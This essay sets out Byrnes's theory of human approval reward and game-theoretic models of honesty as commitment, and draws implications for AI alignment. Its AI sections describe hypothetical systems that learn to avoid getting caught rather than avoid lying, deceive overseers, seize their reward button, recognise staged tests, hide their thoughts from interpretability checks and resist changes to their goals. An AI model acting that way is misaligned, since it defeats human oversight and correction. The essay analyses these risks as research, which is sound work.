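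Byrnes's example of approval reward is a conversation in which Zoe and another person are paying attention to each other. The other person feels good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if she seems annoyed, so he learns to want Zoe to like him and what he does. The effect is strongest with people he likes and thinks important, whom Byrnes calls "friends and idols". Approval reward leads people to help one another and follow norms, but also to flatter, dodge blame and compete for credit.

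### Why it works when nobody is watching

So far, the theory could describe someone who is honest only around other people. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how people could also be honest when alone. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a big spider, but not one that directly detects a spider that has crawled out of view. If the brain issued a negative reward only at the sight of the spider, people would soon learn to feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks this wouldn't work because the reward circuitry also learns to respond to thoughts that resemble the sight of a spider, so the thought that it is still in the room produces a real negative reward.

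Byrnes thinks approval works the same way. Someone who realises that a confusing remark she heard an hour ago was a compliment may feel pleased, although nothing has happened except a thought. Imagining a friend's admiration also brings some reward, which is weaker than the reward of impressing the friend in person but available at any time. He suspects that many people think about how they look to others as often as 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks this is often what people mean by pride.

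The reward therefore applies to plans as well as to finished acts. A person who thinks about cheating may picture how it would look to someone she admires, and the plan will feel bad before she acts. Jones could have felt the disapproval of other golfers at the eleventh hole even though none of them could see his ball. The theory also fits Tetlock's observation that some people feel tainted by just considering a taboo trade-off, though other theories could explain that too. A reader of Byrnes's essay compared the idea to Adam Smith's view that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and that they judge themselves through an imagined impartial spectator.

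But approval reward is not a constraint. If someone is sure that a friend will never find out she did something the friend would disapprove of, Byrnes expects the reward to still discourage her, though perhaps only slightly. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and feeling anxious for a while even though you know the spider can't get out. A large enough gain could outweigh the discomfort. People can also avoid the discomfort by not thinking about the person who would disapprove, by coming to see that person as an enemy, or by finding new friends.

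The theory also leaves open which rules people will keep. Thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds rather than forty-year-olds, and a person whose idols admire ruthlessness may take pride in being ruthless. Approval reward could explain why people keep rules at all, but a developer who copied it in an AI system would still need the system to admire people with good rules.

### The robot and the hidden button

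Byrnes thinks that secretly pressing a reward button whenever you notice a robot following the rules would not produce the same result, because the robot would learn to want to be seen following them and would be willing to deceive people.

When no one is watching, the robot earns nothing for following a rule, but it can break the rule without penalty and keep whatever the shortcut gained. Suppose the robot initially came to like following rules in general. Following a rule would predict reward only some of the time, while being seen following one would predict it much better. As the robot kept learning, a desire to be seen following rules would replace its desire to follow them. The button has to be secret because a robot that knew about it would want someone to press it, and might eventually seize it.

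Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it responds to an agent's outward behaviour and circumstances but not its thoughts. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he argues that a powerful learner with such a reward function would learn to avoid getting caught lying rather than to avoid lying. Similarly, a system rewarded when a person is happy might drug that person by force. Human approval reward avoids this problem to some extent because the brain's reward function has access to the brain's own thoughts. Someone planning a lie can therefore feel bad about it while still planning it, even if the plan is to avoid getting caught.

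One reader objected that secret rule-breaking might earn less than honesty if opportunities were rare and punishments heavy. The reader argued that people are good at spotting false friends, and that developers could examine an AI system's inner workings and test it in staged situations. Byrnes replied that pretending is easy for an agent that doesn't mind lying, and that a capable system would recognise the tests. He also thinks that using signs of scheming inside the system to correct it would train it to hide its thoughts.

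The robot example shows which desire the reward favours in the long run, but not how quickly the better desire would disappear. It also assumes that the robot keeps learning from cases when nobody is watching. If developers stop adjusting a system before release, a useful habit from training might survive, because the system would no longer learn that the habit sometimes goes unrewarded.

### Wishes about what to want

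People often want sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they liked it. Byrnes thinks most of these wishes about their own desires come from approval reward. If a person's friends admire long walks and look down on reading, she may regard walking as what she truly wants and reading in bed as a weakness. If her friends were studious, she might see the two desires the other way round. In both cases, the desires she wishes she had are roughly those that would impress her friends and idols if they could read her mind.

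He expects an agent without approval reward to want to keep whatever goals it has, like the system in Turner's example that wants to keep caring about bananas. People, by contrast, are often glad that their values changed as they grew up.

Caring about approval can make a person's values less stable. She may accept correction from people she admires, which is what developers want from an AI system, but she may also abandon a good rule when she starts to admire different people. Byrnes notes that the effect is only partial, because approval also shapes whom a person admires, which can mildly lock her values in. If she wants to impress a particular person in the future, she also has a reason to preserve that goal, as she would with any other.

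### What neuroscience supports

Parts of this case are well established. Brains learn from reward, and psychologists generally accept that people and other animals find social contact and approval rewarding. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of the neuroscience, describes circuits that help an animal judge social encounters as good or bad, and discusses how prolonged isolation may make company unpleasant. In the hypothalamus, one group of neurons is active during hunger and another when the animal is full, and each group inhibits the other.

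Byrnes proposes that the hypothalamus contains a similar pair of groups for "friend" and "enemy", as part of a circuit behind both compassion and spite. Nobody has identified these groups. Byrnes suspects they are among hundreds of small groups that researchers have yet to study, especially in humans. The hypothalamus is too small for standard brain scans to show readily, as the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre points out, so the groups would be hard to find in living people.

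Other parts of the theory are also conjecture. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in 2024, Byrnes claims that the brain combines inborn reactions to faces, voices and movement into a general signal that a person is thinking of someone else. In the 2026 preprint, he argues that the brain is divided into a part that learns from scratch and a part whose workings the genes specify, and he presents this argument as his own. He draws on research into several brain regions, including the amygdala, but he assembled the overall mechanism himself.

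A critic argued that the mechanism would make people afraid of too many things. Someone who saw a spider in a dark corner would also learn to fear the corner, the person next to her and the fabric she was wearing. Byrnes answered that attention moves about ten times a second, and that the brain forces it back to the spider at the moment of fright, so the fear attaches mainly to the spider.

Byrnes's argument about AI would hold even if many of these details were wrong. He says that several circuits could do what he attributes to one. But the argument does require approval reward to be inborn, because if people learned it from experience, an AI system might learn something similar. As evidence, Byrnes points to how early children begin to care what others think, and to how hard people find it to stop caring even when those opinions have no consequences.

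One reader suggested that pleasing the community might simply be a sensible policy in an unpredictable world. A customer who tips at a restaurant she will never visit again strengthens a habit that usually serves her well. Byrnes replied that clever agents learn when to drop such habits. He generally wears boots in the snow, but he understands why, so he can tell when shoes will do. A system that treated honesty this way would drop it whenever lying was safe. He thinks people evolved an inborn drive partly because they are too bad at long-term planning to rely on calculation.

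Another reader thought the concept was too broad. Byrnes uses it to explain why someone saves for a car, since she can feel proud of her plan from the first day, but she may just want the car. He agrees that approval is only one of dozens of drives and that others can support long plans. The objection still has some force, because a theory that can attribute almost any act to an imagined audience is hard to test. It would be more convincing if Byrnes specified which acts approval could not explain.

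### How enforcement begins

People also punish those who break norms, and Byrnes thinks they do this partly for approval. If Carol's friends admire honesty, she can show that she shares their values by criticising a liar. One reader pointed out that this works only if her friends already know that people punish what they dislike. If nobody had ever punished anyone, punishing a liar would not show her friends what she values, so approval could not have started the practice, though it might sustain it.

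Byrnes answered with a two-stage account. First, a conflict can make people angry and lead them to treat each other as enemies, which can include punishment. For example, if one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one, each is making the other's evening worse. Second, other people learn that anger usually shows what someone objects to, so Carol can earn approval by getting angry at liars. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes had not worked out exactly how a conflict turns a friend into an enemy.

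Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so helped to pass norms on. This supports Byrnes's view that approval matters, but not his claim about imagined observers. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a broader theory in which people have psychological mechanisms for learning norms, obeying them and punishing those who don't. If enforcement depends on a separate mechanism, a developer who copied only the approval reward might build a system that followed norms but did little to enforce them.

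This would matter in a society with many AI systems. Byrnes thinks institutions work because about 99 per cent of people (a rough guess) follow and enforce norms as ends in themselves, so honest police officers and judges can usually deal with the dishonest ones. He counts psychopaths among the exceptions. He expects zero per cent of future general AI systems to treat norms this way unless developers do something about it.

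### Three forecasts for AI

Byrnes makes separate predictions for three kinds of AI. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, so he expects them to show some of the behaviour that approval reward produces in people. Pessimists consider this behaviour fake or fragile. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to develop into AI that can do everything people can.

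His second forecast is about agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, which he thinks are the more likely route to such AI. These would have no approval reward unless programmers wrote it in, and nobody yet knows how. Almost all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist. Even a correct copy of the human circuit might work differently in a machine that did not grow up with a human body, at human speed, among people. Companies might also leave out the approval reward for competitive reasons.

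The third kind is the ideal utility maximizer, a theoretical agent that always chooses whatever best achieves a fixed set of goals. Byrnes thinks that, under common assumptions, approval reward could not affect such an agent the way it affects people. He believes this is one reason theorists who work with these models and people who reason from everyday life often misunderstand each other.

Many readers challenged the first forecast. They argued that developers already use a growing amount of reinforcement learning on language models, and that a model that began by imitating people might keep human motives as it became more capable. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says there are only two possibilities. In the first, language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, so they never go far beyond human knowledge and some other kind of AI overtakes them.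 In the second, developers find a way to make language models learn from results without limit, and the models become ruthless.

Byrnes defends this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To match what humans have done since the Stone Age, they would have to invent whole sciences without outside help. They would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep, or their mistakes would accumulate. Byrnes thinks this choice would have to depend on results, and that over time the lessons from those results would far outweigh whatever the models had learned from human text.

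One reader thought it more than 50 per cent likely that a good character would survive. Developers could keep training that character as the system learned, and people also learn from results without losing their values, because they interpret new experiences through those values. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that human influence must fade. But the extra training would have to change the system's motives as well as its visible behaviour, which is the difficulty in the robot example. Byrnes has said he would definitely be confused by a system that learned by reinforcement alone, without first imitating people, and did not turn out ruthless.

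### Fooling or editing the judge

Even a system with approval reward might find easier ways to get approval than deserving it. One reader worried that it would deceive people, as a simulated robot arm once did when it learned to look as though it had grasped an object. It might also edit the part of itself that imagines people's reactions, which humans can hardly do. Byrnes shares these concerns. He has no proof that approval reward would fail in a powerful AI system, but he doesn't claim it would work, and says he needs to think about it more.

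Another reader claimed to have done something like this editing without technology, by replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character they chose. They said they then began to feel proud of selfish acts and were hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. One anonymous report is weak evidence, but it illustrates a real gap in the theory, because an imagined judge can restrain people only if they can't choose one who suits them.

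An AI system might also have no interest in human approval to begin with. A third reader observed that people know birds have preferences, but nobody cares whether a bird approves of their lunch. A system could regard people the same way and seek the approval of other AI systems instead. Byrnes answered that this depends on the design, because programmers could adjust parts of the system that have no counterpart in a human brain. He thinks researchers will need a much more detailed plan before they can say whose approval the system would value, and whether that would change once it could modify itself or build a successor.

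## When selection favours people who keep rules at a cost

If people have something like approval reward, it sometimes leaves them worse off. Someone too ashamed to keep a wallet she finds in an empty street ends up poorer than someone who would keep it. Selection should have weakened such feelings unless they also brought an advantage, and economists studying bargaining found a possible one.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a person can gain by losing an option. Suppose a house is worth $200,000 to its owner and $300,000 to the only buyer. If the owner will take any price above $200,000, and the buyer knows it, he can offer $201,000 and expect her to accept. But if she is so proud that any offer below $280,000 would make her refuse to sell at all, and he knows it, his best offer is $280,000. Her pride would cost her $1,000 if he offered $201,000 anyway, but it gives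 him a good reason not to.

Her pride is a *commitment device*, something that binds an agent to a later act it would otherwise have reason to avoid. It helps her only if the buyer knows about it before making an offer. Otherwise the buyer would still make the low offer, and she would refuse it and lose the sale. Much of the later theory is therefore about *observability*, or how well others can tell what kind of agent they face before they deal with it.

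### Guilt, anger and love as commitment devices

The economist Jack Hirshleifer applied this idea to feelings in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1984, published in print in 1987). He considered cases in which one person acts first and another responds. If the second person is the kind who returns favours even when she has nothing more to gain, the first can safely do her a favour.

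Robert Frank, also an economist, used the example of blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). A blush can give away a lie, but a reputation for blushing helps where people need to trust one another. Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) extends the argument to other emotions. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, guilt can stop a person from cheating even when she calculates that she would gain from it. Anger can make her punish someone who cheated her even if she loses more than she gains by doing so.

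Frank opened the book with an extreme case of anger, a massacre in the feud between the Hatfield and McCoy families. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* notes that the killers were acting against their own interests. But a family known for taking revenge even when it harms itself may suffer fewer attacks. On this view, a feud results when the threat of revenge fails to deter an attack and someone has to carry it out.

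The *ultimatum game*, a standard laboratory experiment, is a milder version. A proposer suggests how to split a sum, say 4 euros, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept 1 euro, so a proposer who knows this will offer no more than that. If the responder would angrily reject anything below 2 euros, the proposer does best to offer 2. Since the first experiments in 1982, many responders have rejected small offers, knowing that this cost them money. Chimpanzees do not seem to share this preference for rejecting small offers.

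Responders seem to react to what the proposer chose as well as to the money. In a 1995 experiment by Blount, they rejected fewer low offers when a computer had generated them. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found in 2003 that responders more readily accepted an unequal split if the proposer's only alternative had been even more unequal. A plain dislike of inequality could also explain why people reject low offers, but it fits these results poorly because the money was the same in each comparison. The results make sense if responders' anger evolved to influence proposers, because a threat cannot influence a computer or a person with no better option. Another explanation is that people carry over habits from repeated dealings.

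Love and friendship could work as insurance. Suppose two friends each have an even chance of a good year, worth 3, or a bad year, worth 0. If only one has a good year, that friend can share, which leaves both with 2. Sharing raises each friend's average from 1.5 to 1.75. But once the year is over, sharing costs the lucky friend 1, so a purely selfish friend would keep everything. Two friends who truly care about each other will share, and both do better over time. This could explain why people care so much about whether affection is sincere, and why they help a friend who can never repay them, because she would have done the same. The Maasai have a relationship called *osotua*, in which partners give only when the other is in need, even if most of the gifts end up going one way.

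The same reasoning applies to honesty about facts that only one person can check. Officials could leave the ruling on the moving ball to Bobby Jones only because they expected him to tell the truth. If nobody believed a golfer, an official would have to accompany him, and other golfers might refuse to play with him.

### How accurately people must judge one another

A simple trust game can show how good people's judgement has to be for honesty to be advantageous. One player, the truster, decides whether to hand something valuable to the other, the trustee. If she doesn't, both get 1. If she does and the trustee honours the trust, both get 2. If the trustee betrays her, the trustee gets 3 and she gets 0.

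Suppose some trustees are honest and always repay, while the others always cheat. The truster judges whether a trustee is honest, and she is right with probability *p*. She trusts only those she judges honest. An honest trustee gets 2 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + *p*. A cheat gets 3 if she misjudges him, which has probability 1 − *p*, and 1 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2*p*. Honest trustees do better when 1 + *p* is greater than 3 − 2*p*, which means *p* must exceed 2/3.

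| Chance of a correct impression (*p*) | Honest trustee's average | Cheat's average | Honest share above which trusting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (pure guesswork) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0% |

Honesty spreads at *p* = 0.8, but cheating spreads at *p* = 0.6, even though trusters are still right more often than not. The required accuracy also rises with the temptation. If a cheat gains *B* from betrayal, honesty spreads only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*B*, so if *B* were 10 instead of 3, *p* would have to exceed 0.9. People who can judge one another well enough to keep small dealings honest may therefore be unable to do so when much more is at stake.

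The last column of the table concerns the truster. She gains 1 by trusting an honest person and loses 1 by trusting a cheat, so she should trust people who look honest only if most of them are. If *p* = 0.8 and 10 of 100 trustees are honest, 8 of the honest ones look honest, but so do 18 of the 90 cheats. A truster who relied on appearances would be wrong more often than right. With 20 honest trustees, 16 honest people and 16 cheats would look honest, so her expected gains and losses would be equal. She therefore benefits on average from trusting people who look honest only if the share of trustees who are honest exceeds 1 − *p*.

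Honesty therefore has trouble spreading when it is rare. While the honest share is below that level, sensible trusters trust nobody and every trustee gets 1, so honesty brings no advantage. The rarer honest people are, the more accurately trusters must judge who is honest for honesty to bring an advantage, and a lone honest person in a large population would gain only if trusters almost never made mistakes. If trusters judged less accurately, honesty could still start in a small group that happened to contain several honest people, or it could build on a concern for others that already existed for another reason, such as the care of children.

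Honest trustees also have trouble displacing cheats completely. Suppose that *p* is still 0.8 but 90 of the 100 trustees are honest. A truster who relies on her impressions will wrongly turn away 18 honest people and average 1.7, while one who trusts everyone will average 1.8. But once all trusters stop judging people, cheats get 3 every time and honest trustees get only 2. Cheats then increase until the honest share falls below *p* and judging people becomes worthwhile again. So if trusters respond sensibly, selection in this example would settle at about four honest trustees for every cheat, even though trusters are fairly good judges of character.

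### When others cannot see what a person wants

The trust game assumes that honest people and cheats already exist. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered the indirect evolutionary approach, a way to study how preferences like theirs might evolve. In these models, each person does what she most prefers, but her reproductive success depends on a material payoff such as food or money. A preference spreads if the people who have it get higher payoffs, whether or not they were trying to.

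This separation helps with an objection to Frank's theory. According to *Emotions as strategic signals*, Frank relies on a version of "constrained maximization", which the philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986. Gauthier thought that a rational person could adopt a policy of cooperating with others who have the same policy, and then stick to it even when she would gain more by cheating. Critics find it hard to see why a rational person would still follow the policy once the other person had cooperated and cheating had become the better choice. In Güth and Yaari's approach, selection changes what people want without having to change how they reason, so nobody has to act against her own preferences. Someone who would feel terrible about keeping the money prefers to return it, so returning it is rational for her.

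What evolves depends heavily on what others can observe. In a simple ultimatum game where proposers can see exactly how little each responder will accept, responders who demand more get better offers and leave more offspring, so demands rise until responders take nearly everything. Real proposers can often choose someone else, and they prefer people who reject less, which would hold demands down.

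In 2007, the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined what evolves when people can observe one another's preferences to different degrees, following earlier work by Ely and Yilankaya. When people can see these preferences, selection tends to favour efficient outcomes, which waste no possible gains. As Alger and Weibull (2013) recount in *Homo Moralis*, when preferences are hidden and people meet at random, the behaviour that evolves is a *Nash equilibrium* of the material payoffs, meaning that nobody could get a higher payoff by changing only her own behaviour. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo had reached a similar conclusion in 2001. Purely selfish preferences prevail under these conditions.

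The trust game shows why. If trusters cannot tell honest people from cheats, they trust both equally, and the cheats make more from it. Trusters eventually learn not to trust anyone, and everybody gets 1 instead of the 2 they could have had. Like the owner's secret temper, a hidden conscience leaves the person who has it worse off, because it doesn't lead anyone to treat her better.

### When like meets like

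Random meeting is an unrealistic assumption, because people deal mostly with relatives, neighbours, colleagues and others like themselves. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull kept the assumption of hidden preferences but dropped random meeting. They found that selection then favours a mixture of selfishness and a motive resembling Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. They call a person with this mixture *Homo moralis*. If she does *x* and her partner does *y*, she values the result as

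*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) · π(*x*, *y*) + κ · π(*x*, *x*)

Here π(*x*, *y*) is her actual material payoff, and π(*x*, *x*) is the payoff she would get if her partner did the same as she does. Her degree of morality is κ (kappa), which runs from 0 to 1. She is purely selfish at 0, and at 1 she does whatever would work best if everyone did it, regardless of what her partner actually does.

Alger and Weibull's main result is that selection favours a κ equal to the *index of assortativity*, σ (sigma), which is roughly the chance that someone with a rare new preference meets another person who has it. For full siblings, σ is one half, because when a child gets a rare trait from one parent, a sibling gets it from the same parent half the time. The calculation is the same whether parents pass the trait on through genes or upbringing. If people meet at random, σ is 0, so κ is 0 and only selfishness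 survives.

We can see why κ should equal σ by imagining a few newcomers whose unusual preference makes them do *x* while everyone else does *y*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and gets π(*x*, *x*). Otherwise she meets an ordinary person and gets π(*x*, *y*). Her average payoff is therefore (1 − σ) · π(*x*, *y*) + σ · π(*x*, *x*), which is what Homo moralis maximises when κ equals σ. In a population of such people, everyone already does what would be best for a newcomer, so no newcomer can do better by acting differently.

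Alger and Weibull illustrate this with a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. Homo moralis always defects if her κ is at most 1/4, always cooperates if it is at least 2/3, and cooperates some of the time in between. For siblings, κ is 1/2, and the formula gives a cooperation rate of two-thirds.

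A moderate tendency for similar people to meet may therefore change nothing. In another of their examples, students leave business school in classes of 100 and have an even chance of forming a partnership with a classmate. If a new ethics course changes the values of about 40 students in one class, σ is roughly 0.2. Partners whose degree of morality equals that σ would still always defect in this prisoner's dilemma.

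Homo moralis also differs from a kind person. Alger and Weibull describe a game in which both players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, the player who chose the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. A visitor with κ = 1 arrives in a country where everyone always chooses the first action. She chooses each action half the time, because that would be the best rule if everyone followed it, and her local partner averages 1. A selfish visitor would choose the second action, which gets him 1 and his partner 2, so the locals would rather meet him.

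This result offers less support for constraints than it may seem to. A κ between 0 and 1 is only a weight, which a large enough personal gain can outweigh. Only someone with κ = 1 ignores what she could gain by taking advantage of her partner, and even she chooses her policy by comparing payoffs, so she would lie if a general practice of lying gave higher payoffs. Selection in the model also cannot favour one type of person over another if they always act alike, because they get the same payoffs. A person who cooperated out of pure habit would do as well as one who reasoned like Kant. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) adds that if the payoffs are sums of money, Homo moralis responds only to how much each person ends up with, which fails to explain several regular findings from experiments.

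The degree of morality can also vary with the partner. If each kind of interaction has its own σ, the same person should act morally with her family and selfishly with strangers in a market. If people can see who belongs to which group, Alger and Weibull's simplest model predicts some morality within a group and none between groups. Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr found a similar pattern in a 2006 experiment on punishment. Bystanders were more likely to punish an unfair act if the victim belonged to their own group, and the offender's group mattered less.

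Alger and Weibull take the matching as given, but people often choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) studies what happens when they can switch partners. People who favour efficient play can find one another and do well if preferences are visible, but if preferences are hidden, they still do well only if they are also parochial. In this model's stable outcomes, everyone pairs with people who carry the same visible label. If switching partners reveals something about a person, the labels can gradually become more informative.

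However, people also apply some rules to everyone. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* discusses norms that people experience as imposed from outside and binding on everyone, whatever their group. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2018 that this experience evolved because it helped cooperators deal mainly with other cooperators. The article adds that the experience does this by committing people. Someone who regards honesty as a demand on everyone will expect it of her partners as well as herself, and may avoid those who fall short. If this is right, even a norm that seems to apply to all of humanity could have spread because it helped people choose their partners.

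### Faking commitment

In a trust game, the person who looks honest but cheats does best. If honest people have a recognisable look, selection should favour cheats who copy it, and as they spread, the look becomes a less reliable sign of honesty. In the example, *p* would fall, and once it dropped below 2/3, honesty would begin to disappear. Biologists describe a similar problem with the "green-beard effect", named after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. A mutant with the beard but without the kindness would receive help without giving any.

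Frank answers that emotions are hard to fake. Most people cannot blush at will, and a cheat who never blushes cannot build a reputation for blushing. A more general answer is that a single emotion causes both the visible sign and the honest behaviour. If guilt makes a person blush and also makes her return the money, a mutation that removed the guilt would also remove the blush, and the cheat would need another way to produce it. This makes mimicry harder but doesn't rule it out. Actors learn to cry on demand, and selection has had a long time to favour better mimics.

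Faking also works only while some people are really committed. If every angry-looking responder were bluffing, proposers would learn to ignore anger. A population of sincere people attracts pretenders, but a population with no committed people is also unstable, because the first few to appear would do better than the rest if others could recognise them reliably enough. The likely result is a permanent contest in which honest people become easier to recognise, cheats become better at imitating them, and everyone else gets better at telling the two apart.

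Some evidence suggests that people can recognise commitment. In a 2018 study by van Leeuwen and colleagues, viewers given only photographs of participants, taken before a version of the ultimatum game, guessed better than chance which of them had rejected an unfair offer. But chance is 0.5, and the trust game requires more than 2/3, so the viewers' accuracy may still be too low to protect honesty. The study also concerned anger at unfair treatment, which people may show more openly than a willingness to cheat. Outside the laboratory, though, people seldom have to rely on a photograph. They can talk to a person, ask her former partners about her and watch her for years.

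Bargaining may not require such accuracy. A responder with a real temper can benefit even if proposers notice it only occasionally, provided the better offers make up for the money she loses by rejecting bad ones. The 2/3 threshold applies to one set of payoffs, and nobody has measured the payoffs or the accuracy among human ancestors.

A 2003 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher provides evidence of both real and pretended commitment. In one version of the ultimatum game, proposers could see which offers a responder had previously accepted or rejected. Responders demanded more in this version, presumably because some of them were building a reputation for toughness. But responders still rejected some positive offers in the version without reputations, where they had nothing to gain by pretending, so at least some of them seem to have been really committed to rejecting low offers.

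Promises provide evidence on both sides. In 2004 Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson studied a game in which one player could keep 60 kronor or invest them. If the first player invested, the money grew to 100 kronor and the second player proposed a division, which the first could accept or reject. More first players invested when the second player could make promises, and second players mostly kept their promises. In other trust experiments, however, people who had already betrayed a partner often won back the partner's trust with a promise or an apology, without giving anything up. Because promises and apologies work even for known cheats, they cannot be a reliable sign of honesty.

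### Commitments that do harm

Commitment can benefit only the person who has it. An honest trustee in the trust game makes both players better off, but a stubborn responder in the ultimatum game only gets a larger share of the same sum. A gangster known for burning down the shops of people who don't pay him also has a commitment device. He loses a customer with each fire, but his reputation keeps the others paying. A theory that explains guilt and love as commitment devices therefore also predicts revenge and extortion.

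Defenders of the theory count this in its favour, because people are capable of all of these. They also think it explains why human morality is so much more elaborate than that of other apes. Members of hunter-gatherer groups are about as closely related to each other as members of chimpanzee or gorilla groups, and other apes also deal repeatedly with the same companions. But humans depend on planning together and dividing up work, often over long periods, which gives them more opportunities to let one another down. They can also make promises and predict what others are likely to do, which matters because a commitment has no effect on a partner who can't anticipate it. The comparison is suggestive, but humans differ from other apes in many ways at once, and cultural competition between groups could explain some of the same facts.

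The New York Review of Books found an apparent paradox in Frank's claim that people who act on their feelings do better for themselves than people who calculate. The paradox disappears if the gain comes from the disposition and the loss from the particular act. An honest trustee gives up 1 each time she repays, taking 2 when she could have kept 3. At *p* = 0.8 she still averages 1.8 against the cheat's 1.4, because people trust her four times as often. She may never think about this advantage and may repay because she would hate to do otherwise. But in all these models her honesty spreads because it brings her more on average. If *p* fell to 0.6, the cheats would leave more descendants than she did, however sincere she was.

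## Why inflexible rules can beat case-by-case judgement

Many people keep rules against their own interests and also refuse to work out what they would gain by breaking them. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has, even if both do the work. But the one who asks learns enough to turn down the rare request that would take too much of her time. Selection should favour refusing to calculate only if the refusal brings a greater benefit than the information would.

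### The envelope game

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, argue that it brings trust. In their model, an agent and a partner deal with each other over many rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. The agent receives an envelope that contains the size of her temptation to defect. The temptation is low (*L*) with probability *p* and high (*H*) otherwise.
2. She chooses whether to look inside.
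3. She cooperates or defects. Her choice can depend on the temptation only if she looked.
4. The partner, who has seen both choices, either ends the relationship or continues it. If she continues, another round follows with probability *w*.

Cooperation gives the agent *a* and the partner *b*. Defection gives the agent *L* or *H*, both larger than *a*, and gives the partner *d*, which is negative.

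Suppose that *a* is 1 and *w* is 0.9. If the agent always cooperates, the relationship lasts ten rounds on average and is worth *a*/(1 − *w*) = 10 to her. Suppose also that the temptation is 4 in 80 per cent of rounds and 25 in the rest. An agent who looks at the temptation and finds 25 will take it, because continuing to cooperate is worth only 10. If she looked in every round, she would always cooperate only if *a*/(1 − *w*) were at least *H*, the larger temptation, which is 25 here.

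An agent who never looks can't pick out the rounds with 25 in them. If she defects, she gets the average temptation, which is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 25 = 8.2. This is less than the 10 she expects from continued cooperation, so she does better to cooperate, and her partner can rely on her even when the envelope contains 25. In general, she does at least as well by cooperating when *a*/(1 − *w*) is at least *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

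However, the agent could simply start looking. Whether that would benefit her depends on how the partner reacts, as her expected totals show:

| Agent's policy | Partner leaves if the agent looks | Partner leaves only if the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Never look, always cooperate | 10 | 10 |
| Look, but always cooperate | 1 | 10 |
| Look, and defect only at 25 | 5.8 | 20.7 |
| Always defect | 8.2 | 8.2 |

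If the partner objects only to defection, the agent should look every time, collect 1 a round until it sees a 25, and then take that instead. If the partner leaves anyone who looks, the agent should never look.

The partner has a reason to leave only if she loses on average by staying with agents who look, so *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* must be below zero. At these odds, a betrayal has to hurt her more than four times as much as a cooperative round helps her. If she gains 1 from cooperation and loses 5 from betrayal, she loses 0.2 in an average round with an agent who defects at 25, so she should leave. If she loses only 3 from betrayal, she gains 0.2 and should stay despite the occasional loss. This may be why people don't mind a calculating business partner who could never do them much harm.

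If an agent never looks, the partner gains nothing by watching for it and might stop paying attention. Hoffman and colleagues answer that watching is worthwhile if there is even a small chance that the agent will look. Some partners can be inattentive without destroying the arrangement, but enough of them, about 72 per cent in the example, must object to looking itself.

The agents in the model don't need to understand any of this. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that started from thousands of random mixtures of strategies, with each strategy spreading in proportion to its payoff. The same equations can describe genetic evolution, learning from reward and the imitation of successful people. In some populations, the agents came to cooperate without looking. In others, where the relationship was worth more than even the high temptation, lookers and non-lookers both survived and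 all of them cooperated. But some populations ended with agents who always defected and partners who mostly left at once, and this bad outcome is stable whatever the payoffs. The model is therefore much stronger evidence that these processes can produce agents who cooperate without looking than that they reliably will.

It also limits how much temptation a rule can withstand. If 25 turned up in 30 per cent of rounds, the average temptation would be 10.3, and even an agent who never looked would do better to defect. The same would happen if the rare temptation rose above 34. An agent who ignores offers isn't affected by a single extraordinary one, but she is affected by a lasting change in what she can expect to gain. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of someone who falls out of love after becoming unexpectedly successful.

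Frank's theory of emotions as commitments requires partners to recognise a feeling that will last, whereas the envelope game requires only that nobody can look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues consider this more realistic, because people who are calculating tend to ask questions and take longer to answer, and their pupils widen and their hearts beat faster. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown that people can't learn to display love while secretly weighing the costs. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the idea to a single encounter, so it doesn't depend on repeated dealings.

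### Rules for when nobody is watching

In a variation of the game, looking also tells the agent how likely the relationship is to continue. If an agent doesn't check whether anyone will be around to reward or punish her, others can trust her even when nobody will be. This could explain why Bobby Jones reported that his ball had moved in the rough at the eleventh hole, when only he had seen it. If he never asked himself whether anyone could see, he would have done the same in front of a crowd.

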